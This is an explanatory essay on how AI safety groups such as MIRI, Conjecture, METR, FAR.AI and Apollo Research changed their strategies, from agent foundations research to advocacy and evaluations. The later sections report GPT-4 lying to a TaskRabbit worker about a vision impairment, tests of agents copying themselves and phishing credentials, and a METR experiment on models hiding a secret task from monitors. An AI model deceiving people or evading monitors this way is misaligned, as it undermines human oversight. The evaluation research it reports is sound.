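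By then Yudkowsky was describing the situation as "incredibly grim". On 1 April 2022 he published the post *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He argued that humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment, and that people should measure their efforts by how much they improved the odds of survival. He counted improvement in doublings of the odds, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for as much as raising it from 10% to about 18%. He meant this partly to guard against despair and against desperate schemes that would do harm.

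The date and title of Yudkowsky's earlier post left readers unsure whether MIRI had adopted a new strategy. In the comments under MIRI's 2024 strategy statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person called the earlier post a fake strategy update. Another said people usually find MIRI candid but thought the earlier post was needlessly confusing. It is good evidence of how pessimistic Yudkowsky had become, but MIRI went on funding its agent foundations team for another two years, so it is poor evidence of a decision by the organization.

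### The end of the agent foundations team

In 2023, MIRI turned towards public communication. When it announced a new leadership team that autumn, MIRI (2023) wrote that it would continue to support various technical research programmes but that they were no longer its top priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that this support was continuing. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with the agent foundations team.

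The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, in which an established nonprofit receives and administers money for a project that has no legal status of its own. Under sponsorship, the team would have relied on donations given specifically for its work, as AI Impacts, another research group under MIRI, already did. The leaders decided that a complete separation made the most sense.

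This time, MIRI explicitly gave its wider strategy as a reason for ending its support of agent foundations. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and more hopeful about an international agreement to halt AI development. Bensinger, who writes on forums in his own name unless he says otherwise, added that the leaders as a group did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though he still thought it good that the research existed. His explanation is less informative than Soares's in 2020, because he did not say whether the leaders had lost confidence in the theory or only in the chance of finishing it before AGI. MIRI was not short of money, as it ended 2024 with about two years of reserves.

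Abram Demski, one of the team's researchers, wrote in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month, and that the process leading to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year (Demski, 2024, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*). So the team's future was probably already in question when MIRI sent out its April newsletter. The newsletter was not false, because MIRI had other technical research to support, but readers could hardly have guessed from it what was coming.

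Demski also disagreed with MIRI about secrecy. He had the impression that private research goes significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets, the opposite of what Soares had predicted in 2018. He was also never clear about what was supposed to happen if MIRI found something good enough. Neither man offered measurements, but Demski's experience supports one of the explanations Soares had left open in 2020, that MIRI went about the work in the wrong way, and suggests that the nondisclosure policy may have been part of the problem.

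### Where the research went

Demski planned to continue much as before. People inside and outside MIRI had told him that this would be better than switching. His main project was the "tiling agents" problem of determining when an agent that can modify itself, or build a successor, will preserve the properties that make it safe. Copying is easy, but it is hard for the agent to trust something at least as intelligent as itself, whose behaviour it cannot predict in detail. Demski hoped that the results would also show when people can justifiably trust an AI system. He intended to publish more and to open some of his research calls to the public, and he began collecting monthly donations online while he applied for grants.

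The team did not re-form elsewhere. One supporter at first thought MIRI's decision was a serious mistake and drafted an open letter against it. After talking with the researchers, the supporter concluded that they would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than staying in an organization with little hope for their work. Supporters then set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, which applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received only relatively small amounts. Most of these researchers would probably still have to apply for money individually. Researchers on neighbouring topics were also looking for funds. ALTER (2024), a nonprofit in Israel, was applying for grants to support Kosoy's theoretical work.

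### Should a group that wants a pause fund the research?

Some readers found the closure inconsistent, because MIRI was now calling for a long halt to the development of advanced AI, and the point of a halt is to use the extra time for something. One reader asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor alignment theory if that was what the world would need the time for.

Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to take on more. He said it was open to promising projects that suited it, whether or not they were about alignment, and whether they would be valuable with a pause or without one. This answers the charge that MIRI had abandoned research on principle. It does not answer the objection about agent foundations in particular, unless MIRI had judged that theory not promising enough.

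According to a footnote in MIRI's January 2024 strategy statement, Soares and Yudkowsky both thought that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, and then have smarter people solve the problem. This may help explain the split, since someone who believes it would use a pause mainly for human enhancement and would have less reason to keep paying today's mathematicians. The reader had anticipated this point, though, and argued that smarter successors would still benefit from as much earlier work as possible. Sponsorship would also have cost MIRI little if the team had raised its own donations. But a commenter who felt fairly good about the split argued that MIRI could now take more controversial positions without tying the researchers to them, and that the researchers might find it easier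 to raise money from groups that disagree with MIRI's political views.

Another objection is that slow progress is weak evidence that a problem cannot be solved. A commenter on the January statement estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. A field can also look stuck for a long time and then move suddenly. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium thought to carry light, before Einstein showed that they did not need it. This is a fair reason to doubt that alignment theory is impossible, but a weaker reason to bet on a breakthrough before a deadline, which MIRI's leaders thought they faced.

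After the closure, a reader asked for a postmortem going back to the 2013 decision to concentrate on technical research. MIRI's two retrospective accounts from 2024 fall well short of that. In its January statement, MIRI quoted Soares's verdict from 2020, and in its end-of-year update it judged that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In neither account did MIRI choose among Soares's three possible causes or describe what the 2017 programme had tried. When a forum user later asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and their costs, an employee answered that MIRI wanted to be able to try many unlikely things without having to justify each one exhaustively, before or afterwards.

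## The turn to public communication and policy

In 2023, ten years after cutting back its public outreach, MIRI made outreach a priority again. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change in a strategy statement in January 2024, in which MIRI set itself three objectives:

- to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from careless or malicious users;
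- to explain its view of the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of that agreement;
- to continue some research, both on alignment and on questions that would help with the other two objectives.

Bourgon expected policy and communication to rank above research from then on.

### MIRI's reasons

Bourgon pointed to three developments in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were "more impressive than some of us expected". The public and policymakers had listened to arguments about extinction more willingly than MIRI had predicted. Scientists had also begun to take the risk more seriously, and he thought public warnings by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, had been pivotal.

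MIRI turned to public communication and policy when it did because of the new models, and because the reactions of the public and scientists made an international agreement look less hopeless.

MIRI already expected AGI fairly soon before 2023, and it said the models pushed its expectations further in that direction. It polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was that AGI was 9 years away. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one person who answered 52. MIRI did not publish a similar poll from before GPT-4, so it is hard to tell how much GPT-4 changed anyone's estimate. Besides timing, Bourgon pointed to the state of the field, writing that all of it, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed.

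Opportunity better explains the timing of the change. Yudkowsky was already deeply pessimistic in 2021, but MIRI did not turn to governments then. Getting countries to agree to a halt and enforce it seemed so obviously difficult that MIRI still had more hope in a technical solution, though little in that either.

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. His essay was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing, according to Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter. The Existential Risk Observatory, another nonprofit, measured the essay's effectiveness and found the results pretty good. In December, a group of senators invited Bourgon and fifteen other people to a forum on AI risk. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking everyone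 for their "p(doom)", the probability they assigned to a catastrophe caused by AI. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest at the start of the year.

Some of MIRI's evidence for doing more outreach came from its own earlier outreach. People at MIRI had begun to act differently before the organization announced a new strategy, as in the young energy firms that Kirtley and O'Mahony studied.

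Judged by the four questions for an announcement, this is about as clear an update as a group can state. Bourgon described MIRI's old view (more hope in a technical solution than in an agreement), gave the evidence against it, stated the new view and tied the new plan to it. He thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan MIRI knew of. He also hoped that even if governments refused to halt AI development now, early groundwork might be useful after a serious AI disaster that people survived.

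### A dissent in a footnote

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, recorded her disagreement in a footnote to the statement. She accepted a short-term push for regulation but thought MIRI was better suited to research in the medium to long term, and she wanted it to hire more people for experimental work. She also disagreed about whom to persuade. She saw a lack of strong technical evidence aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision makers in the labs, and thought MIRI was better placed to supply that than philosophical arguments for the public. She expected more from influencing labs and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation in the following one to three years.

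MIRI took up part of her proposal. In spring 2024, Thiergart and Peter Barnett became the first members of a technical governance team, which planned to grow to between five and eight people by the end of the year. The team would look for weaknesses in labs' voluntary safety policies, answer requests for comment from bodies like the EU and the UN, and advise policymakers. But MIRI did not make research its top priority again, and it parted with its agent foundations team that June.

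### Asking for a worldwide halt

In May, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy written by Gretta Duleba, its communications manager. The aim was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems everywhere, though MIRI still wanted humanity to build smarter-than-human systems once people knew how to do so safely.

Duleba thought this request was so large that lawmakers would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they truly believed that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. Politicians usually form coalitions by making concessions, and she expected those concessions to weaken any law meant to prevent extinction until it no longer worked. On this view, a milder message might win more allies, but the law they supported would be too weak to help.

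In the meantime, MIRI asked governments and labs to install an "off-switch", meaning international agreements, controls on computing power and working procedures that would let them stop dangerous AI development if they later decided to. This was much easier to support than MIRI's other request, because a government can back such preparations without accepting that AI will probably kill everyone.

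MIRI wanted to reach policymakers, their advisers (especially those with a background in national security) and the general public. It also planned to keep talking to highly technical people, because only they could hold its arguments to a high standard. It would begin with material that would stay useful for years, such as a new website and a short book, and use interviews and social media to direct people to that material. It left protests and demos of frightening AI abilities to other groups. It also hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose limited time and energy were already restricting what it could do.

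The first year went slowly. According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, the team began the year with two people and hired three more by the end of April. Staff agreed about the danger and the need for a halt, but by spring Duleba considered their disagreements about how audiences think a major obstacle to publishing anything. Senior staff knew the many ways clever readers misunderstand MIRI's arguments. The new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, and each group doubted that the other's approach would work. The new website missed its planned launch dates in 2024, and demand for interviews fell somewhat from 2023. Some of the team were disappointed with how little they had published, and for 2025 they resolved to speak sooner and accept some awkward phrasing.

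### The book and the draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book argues that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with methods and knowledge anything like today's, every person on Earth will die. According to MIRI (2025), it reached number 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list, and interviews with the authors drew millions of views. Some reviewers called it a must-read, while others dismissed it. People with very different views endorsed it, including the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the economist Ben Bernanke. MIRI did not publish a sales figure, but it reported that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned.

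The governance team worked on what a halt would involve in practice. It first asked whether anyone could monitor the computing power used for frontier AI, then helped write a draft treaty and later expanded it into a fuller draft international agreement. Its members also joined the working groups on the EU's code of practice for AI. In late 2025, a Canadian House of Commons committee invited Bourgon to testify, and Aaron Scher, a researcher on the team, spoke about verification to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board.

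By then about seven people at MIRI worked full-time on communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI's middle budget projection for 2026 was $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. Most of that research was governance work, and only a small amount of alignment research remained.

For 2026, MIRI planned to write less new material, respond faster to the news and help others who were warning their own audiences. It started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and published a series of memos. One collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures to show that China was willing to cooperate on AI. Another described how an internal OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. MIRI also gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book.

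The effect of MIRI's appearances is much harder to measure than their number. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, and that conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier. These are impressions from an interested party, and politicians often praise books out of politeness. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence, and at the end of 2025 it was still planning to hire someone to measure which arguments worked.

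MIRI cannot take credit for most of the change in public attitudes either. ChatGPT made AI part of daily life, and Hinton and Bengio had scientific standing that MIRI lacked. Some of the shift that MIRI cited as a reason for its new strategy would have happened even if MIRI had published nothing in 2023.

### Conjecture's research and what it learned

Conjecture, a London company, took up advocacy by a different route. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in March 2022. Most of its early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that trained and released open language models. Conjecture (2022) expected AGI soon and thought it would probably develop from current machine-learning methods. The company had started with language models, so GPT-3 did not force it to change the kind of system it studied.

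The founders chose a for-profit company because they thought investors and products would let them expand alignment research quickly. They kept complete control of the company. Their backers included Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the founders of the payments company Stripe.

In November 2022 the company published a frank assessment, Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022). It had judged each of its original projects in turn:

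| Project | What Conjecture tried | Its verdict after eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding language models | Treating a model like GPT-3 as a simulator of many characters, instead of as an agent with goals of its own | A popular post, but experienced researchers did not find it helpful; progress much slower than expected |
| Interpretability | Describing a network in terms of regions called polytopes, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things | A new perspective with negligible practical use so far |
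| History and philosophy of alignment | Comparing approaches and asking why the problem is hard | Clarified Conjecture's own strategy, but mostly pointed at the hard problem without solving any of it |
| Refine, an incubator for independent researchers | Helping five people develop research agendas of their own | Participants learned a lot, but no radically different agendas came out of it |

Conjecture wrote that, overall, most of its efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". Few organizations have cited lack of progress so plainly or so early as a reason for changing strategy. But eight months is very little time for research, and Conjecture was looking for results that would make people say "woah". MIRI had worked on its 2017 programme for more than three years before Soares called it largely a failure. Conjecture also blamed some of its own habits. It had spent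 months making its research attractive to funders and had polished papers for too long to avoid embarrassing itself. Those problems justified changing its working habits, but it did not necessarily need a new focus.

Conjecture also changed its view of coordination, by which it meant cooperation among alignment groups and persuasion of other machine-learning researchers. It had doubted that this was practical, but it found other groups more eager to cooperate than expected and learned that many people in machine learning had never heard a strong technical argument for alignment. It now saw an opportunity to talk to researchers, though not yet to the public. It also wished it had built products and approached venture capitalists sooner, because grants for alignment could not pay for its plans.

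### Cognitive emulation

Three months later, Conjecture announced a new main research direction in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). It proposed to build AI systems that think roughly the way people do, so that a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture wanted to copy the steps of human reasoning, not simulate a brain, using ordinary software for some steps and neural networks for others.

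Cognitive emulation depends on keeping track of computations that work for unknown reasons, which Conjecture called "Magic" and which include most of modern machine learning. Developers usually make a model more capable by training a larger one, which adds Magic. A cognitive emulation would use as little Magic as possible and mark each place where it did. Its developers could then limit what the system can do and notice if it was about to exceed human abilities. As a test, replacing the people in a safety scheme with these systems should not much change how the scheme behaves.

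Conjecture hoped that limited, controllable systems could speed up the research needed to align more powerful ones, but it did not present this approach as a full solution to alignment. A careless or malicious user could still do harm with such a system, and the company conceded that its path to AGI would be slower than the usual one. It withheld most technical details because other developers were racing to build the most general AI they could.

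Readers disagreed about the change. In a discussion of *Cognitive Emulation*, one commenter argued that a small group does the most good by producing parts that others can use, such as Conjecture's interpretability work, and that the new plan would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. Another replied that a proposal that is very different and not obviously bad deserves some credit, since hardly anyone knows how to do alignment.

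In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) wrote that most of what the company had tried had not worked, and that after many months of dead ends it was "all in" on cognitive emulation. It now had 20 staff and was working with its first business customers. He described systems that would break a job into simple steps and carry out each one without error, as many times as the customer wanted, but gave no test results. He also pointed out that companies wanted to buy this kind of reliability. The plan may have been sound, but it also suited a company that had decided it needed products and investors, so the need for resources probably influenced the choice along with the lack of progress on earlier work. In December 2024, Leahy and Alfour, in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, presented the company's plans for 2025 and beyond, and warned that humanity was unlikely to survive if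 AI continued on its current path.

### From Conjecture to ControlAI

Conjecture's leaders campaigned while the company continued its research. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a series of forum posts assessing alignment groups, described Leahy as giving many interviews and doing a lot of outreach to British policymakers and to researchers at large AI companies. He took part in the first international AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in 2023.

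A separate nonprofit, ControlAI, did much of the later campaigning. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, had worked on policy at Conjecture. ControlAI's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI, which is close to MIRI's demand. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now ControlAI's US director. An online essay, *The Man Who Built AI Says It Could Kill Us All*, dates his move to March 2026. Unlike MIRI, Conjecture did not announce that it was giving up research for advocacy, but its best-known founder left for an organization that already did advocacy full-time. It is unclear whether Conjecture still develops cognitive software without him.

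ControlAI can show more concrete results than most such groups. It has briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, according to the same essay. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in the United States and Labour MP Alex Sobel in Britain introduced bills to ban the development of superintelligence. A critical article, *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026), quotes a TIME report that ControlAI wrote the British bill and consulted on the American one. The article originally claimed that the group drafted both bills, but was later corrected. Sobel thanked ControlAI in the House of Commons.

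ControlAI therefore deserves credit for the text of one bill and for some influence on another. It is unknown whether Sanders would have introduced a similar bill without ControlAI's advice. Introducing a bill is also far easier than passing one. Conjecture deserves less of the credit, since its former staff did this work for another organization. The bills proposed measures similar to those in MIRI's book, published a year earlier, but that is weak evidence that the book led to them.

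### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit founded in 2022, works mainly on experiments and on tests for AI models, but it added advocacy to this research. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and other public figures.

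The sentence did not ask for any particular law, so people who disagreed about policy could all sign it. MIRI cited it as evidence that concern about extinction had become respectable, and it was good evidence of that. But it did little to show that the signers would accept a halt, and the companies whose leaders signed it went on building larger models.

The center's advocacy later became more specific when its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The center expanded into campaigning without giving up its research, and that same year it helped create WMDP, a test of whether a model has knowledge that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry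 out cyberattacks.

### Objections to advocacy

One reader who welcomed MIRI's new strategy worried that it had probably recruited its staff for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, neither of which makes a person good at politics. Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, made a similar point in a footnote, and the delays of 2024 seemed to support it. MIRI acknowledged that it was new to this work and would make mistakes. When people later asked about its plans for 2026, MIRI suggested treating the book as partial evidence of its ability to succeed outside its old field.

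The book shows that MIRI can reach a large audience. It is weaker evidence that MIRI can change laws, which takes different skills. An employee told Roko, a forum user who had asked what MIRI was doing, that its charitable status also limited its work in Washington. But governments that want to verify how other countries use computer chips need technical advice, and MIRI's research background should help it provide that.

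Another common complaint is that advocacy discourages technical work. A commenter on the January statement thought MIRI had done harm by giving up, because this demoralized young people who might have solved the problem. If enough of them left, the prediction that nobody will solve alignment in time could become partly self-fulfilling. Someone else in the discussion also found MIRI's decision demoralizing but disagreed with the conclusion. He argued that an organization should do what it thinks works, and not continue with something it thinks is hopeless in order to trick other people into trying. MIRI took a similar position. Bourgon wrote that giving up would be a mistake, but so would adopting optimistic assumptions to keep one's spirits up. No one in the exchange had figures on how many people had left alignment research or stayed away from it.

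The dispute about credibility is partly about tone. Several people told Duleba that MIRI should be more diplomatic, stay within the range of opinions that politicians consider acceptable and avoid harming its reputation by seeming weird. She answered that many groups already did this, and that people who worked for them often agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She also thought audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that MIRI might lose some invitations in the short term but would keep a reputation for honesty. The book's endorsements suggest bluntness did not put off everyone in politics or national security, but they don't show how many people it did put off.

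A deeper worry is that MIRI may be wrong about how hard alignment is. If it tells the world that alignment is too hard to solve in time, and the labs then seem to make progress, people may stop listening to anything else it says about AI. The commenter who raised this worry thought the progress need not be real, since most people could not tell the difference. He still favoured a pause. He put the chance of losing most of the future's value to an alignment failure at about one half. Even if alignment succeeded, he thought the chance of losing most of that value would be about one half, because people might use the technology unwisely. He wanted campaigners to use arguments about unwise use too.

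A member of MIRI's staff replied that MIRI did not rely only on the argument that alignment is difficult, since it is simpler to show policymakers that the problem is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it. But he was reluctant to talk more about people misusing AI, because a government that fears its rivals will use superintelligence against it has a reason to build it first, and he thought it very unlikely that anyone could control the first such systems. Others in the discussion added that people should trust MIRI less if it turned out to be wrong. That is a fair answer about MIRI's own reputation, but the commenter also worried that groups wanting a pause for other reasons could lose credibility along with MIRI.

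## The new empirical nonprofits of 2022 and 2023

As MIRI's leaders lost hope in technical research, other people started nonprofits to do more of it. ARC Evals (now METR) and FAR.AI began in 2022. Apollo Research followed in May 2023, and Palisade Research was running its first experiments that summer. All four run experiments on existing AI models, as Redwood Research had done since 2021.

### What made small experimental groups possible

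Small groups can't afford to train their own large language models, so they can experiment only on models that others provide. By 2023 they could get access to such models in two ways. OpenAI and Anthropic sold access through APIs, which let a customer's program send text to a model on the company's computers and receive a reply. Meta and others released models that people could download, inspect and retrain. ARC Evals built its first test agents on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude through their APIs. Palisade needed a model it could retrain, because it was studying how cheaply someone could undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

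The groups also needed people, and beginners seem to have been easier to find than people who could supervise them. Palisade's director said in AXRP's podcast interview *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024) that the group's work on Llama took place during the summer 2023 session of MATS, a training programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors. FAR.AI's founders had noticed many talented people who wanted to work on AI safety but had no stepping stone into the field. One commenter on *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, Millidge and colleagues, 2023) hoped that the new group would take on novices with perhaps 500 hours of experience from an introductory course, who needed mentors before they could contribute research of their own.

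Shared offices saved new groups from having to set up on their own. METR works in a Berkeley co-working space alongside other AI safety groups, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times profile reprinted in The Star. FAR.AI runs a co-working space in Berkeley, and its co-founder Adam Gleave sits on METR's board. Apollo was in a co-working space in Whitechapel, London, when a journalist visited for Prospect's *Can we make AI safe?* This closeness probably helps the groups find staff and collaborators, but it may also lead them to share blind spots.

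Funders were willing to back groups with almost no track record. Apollo announced itself on 30 May 2023 with a starting team of eight and an estimated first-year shortfall of $1.4 million. In June, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant that more than covered the shortfall (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023). It had recommended $625,000 for FAR.AI six months earlier (*FAR AI — General Support (2022)*, 2022).

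### Testing whether a model could copy itself

Beth Barnes, who had done safety research at OpenAI, ran ARC Evals as a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Paul Christiano, ARC's head, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, advised her. ARC Evals concentrated on whether a model could survive on a rented server, obtain money and use it to run more copies of itself. If a model clearly can't do this, its developer has a simple argument that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and outsiders can check that argument by experiment. If it can, the copies might keep earning money, multiplying and improving themselves, and it becomes hard to put a limit on the damage.

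A language model only produces text, so ARC Evals researchers wrote programs that could act on its output. Each program gave the model a goal and a list of possible actions, such as running code or opening a web page. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose an action, then the program carried it out and returned the result so the model could choose the next one. A person watched for steps that could do harm in the real world. If the model tried to email a stranger, for instance, a researcher intercepted the message and answered it in the stranger's place.

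OpenAI gave ARC early versions of GPT-4 to test in this way before the release in March 2023. In preliminary experiments, the model was ineffective at replicating on its own. In an episode that became famous, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment. The group later wrote in a forum post, *ARC Evals new report*, that the excerpt about this exchange had received more attention than it expected.

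Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) published the first full report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and ran each one once on twelve tasks. The easiest task was to find a password in a set of files. Others included counting the dogs in a picture, setting up a language model on a rented server, and tricking a student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up login details. The researchers thought any agent able to replicate in the wild would complete most or all of the tasks.

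The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps before failing at an obstacle. In the task with the student, one agent took more than a hundred actions and wrote a personalized message, but it had researched a different person with the same name. When a model refused, the overseers edited its reply so that it would continue, because they wanted to measure ability rather than willingness.

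Kinniment and colleagues did not treat the failures as proof of safety, because other people might build better agents from the same models, and the researchers had not retrained the models to do better at the tasks. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further, completed three more tasks than the early version. The researchers also thought their tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

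Some readers thought the report still made the models look too weak. One of them asked ordinary ChatGPT to count dogs in an image, gave it only error messages as help, and got a program that worked reasonably well. He argued that what matters is whether any agent can ever do a task, and that ARC Evals had tested only whether its own agents did it on a single try. The group replied that it was demonstrating a method, and that agents often came close before failing on a very small problem. The reader was right that such a test can't show the most a model could do, but Kinniment and colleagues had said the same. His own trial also relied on a person to pass messages back, a kind of help the group had stopped allowing.

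### Leaving ARC

ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave its parent, ARC. In December it became a separate nonprofit under the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. According to METR's *Updates*, it left because it was "wrapping up our incubation period at ARC".

On this account, ARC had housed the evaluations team until it could run itself. While still part of ARC, the team described itself as "largely siloed" from the rest of the organization, which continued its theoretical research after the split. The explanation does not involve any change of belief about AI or about ARC's theory, unlike MIRI's explanation for parting with its own theorists six months later.

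### METR's later work

METR's best-known result is a chart showing growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its researchers paid software experts to do a set of programming and AI research tasks, recorded how long each one took, and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's "time horizon" is, roughly, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete reliably. For several years this length doubled about every seven months, and by April 2026 it was doubling every three to four months. Investors and AI companies began to follow the chart closely. Critics pointed out that it covers only programming and AI research. Nathan Witkin, one of the harshest, thought its method was so flawed that the chart was close to useless.

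METR has also published evidence that made AI look less capable. In 2025 it ran a randomized trial in which 16 software developers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The developers estimated that the tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. By early 2026 METR estimated that the tools were probably speeding developers up by about 20%. METR's decision to publish the 2025 result suggests that it wanted to do more than raise the alarm about AI.

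Since then METR has moved from studying what agents can do to studying what they might do against their developers' wishes, and whether anyone would notice. Its *Progress Report* (2025) lists three main lines of work: measuring capabilities, testing automated monitors that watch AI agents, and assessing the risk that companies lose control of their systems. In one monitoring experiment, a model worked on an ordinary software task while secretly carrying out another. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning were much better at detecting the secret task.

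METR also changed its view of when outsiders should test a model. Its early work with companies centred on models they were about to release. In January 2025 it argued that models can be dangerous before release, because companies use them internally first. In 2026 it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as whole companies, including their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), repeating such an assessment periodically looks like a much more promising way to assess misalignment than judging one model at the moment of release.

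METR worked on governance almost from the start. In 2023, while still part of ARC, it responded to a US government consultation on AI accountability. It also promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to stronger safeguards as tests show its models becoming more capable. Many developers have since adopted them. METR now earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

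METR had about 30 people in April 2026 and announced new commitments of around $71 million that August. In 2023, its website listed finding new security flaws among the things AI would probably be able to do "at some point". METR has since deleted that item, explaining in a footnote that AI systems can now do it.

### FAR.AI's change from a service to an institute

FAR.AI began as the Fund for Alignment Research, led by four academics. Ethan Perez had just finished a doctorate at New York University. Adam Gleave, who had also worked at DeepMind, and Scott Emmons were doctoral students at Berkeley, and Claudia Shi was one at Columbia. They noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution to hire them through. FAR would recruit and manage engineers and lend them out, which the founders called "a technical team as a service". At first it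 supported the founders' own projects for free, and it planned to charge heavy users at cost later.

The founders gave a practical reason for starting the group and did not claim that language models had changed what alignment researchers should study. They were hiring in three areas: language, learning from human feedback, and finding weaknesses in systems that outperform people at one narrow task, such as the Go program KataGo.

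Even so, most of FAR's early results were about language models. One was a method for training a model on written comments about its output. A written comment can describe what was wrong, unlike the comparisons in the backflip experiment, so the founders hoped the method would need less data. FAR also launched a competition to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. Such tasks are interesting for alignment because developers usually expect a larger model to avoid a smaller one's mistakes.

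By 2026 FAR.AI was an institute with its own research staff and agenda. In January it announced funding commitments of more than $30 million and planned to grow from 15 researchers to over 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It was setting up a technical governance division, whose work would include finding ways for outsiders to verify developers' claims about the safety of their models. It also planned to offer fellowships to at least 20 people a year and increase its international workshops from two to three a year.

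This counts as a pivot, since FAR.AI's original service, lending out engineers, is no longer its main activity. But the founders had said from the beginning that they would favour the research agendas they found most promising, so the group may have drifted towards its own agenda without any single decision. FAR.AI presented its expansion as growth and did not say that the original service had been a mistake.

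### Apollo Research and deception

Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo while finishing a doctorate in machine learning at the University of Tübingen, after working part-time for Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. Apollo chose a narrower problem than ARC Evals did. Its founders worried that a model could be misaligned and hide this from the people overseeing it. They thought many of the worst AI scenarios depended on such deception, and that detecting it would help with almost everything else. They expected companies to understand their models better before releasing them, and lawmakers to have concrete failures to examine.

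Hobbhahn and colleagues planned to break deception down into abilities that are easier to test, such as having goals, planning and knowing that one is an AI in a test. Testing these abilities separately would also make the experiments safer. They compared this to showing that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but doesn't know how to build one. They also planned to work on interpretability, because they expected that sufficiently capable models would eventually fool every test of their behaviour and evaluators would need to look inside the models. They admitted that interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the best models, and wanted their own interpretability experiments to "fail fast".

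They did not think any of this would make advanced AI safe. But reliable tests for deception would let developers catch a failure, learn from it and try again, rather than having only one chance to align a very powerful system. The founders also made an unusual commitment to say publicly if their tools proved inadequate for finding dangerous models, and to argue in that case against building such models.

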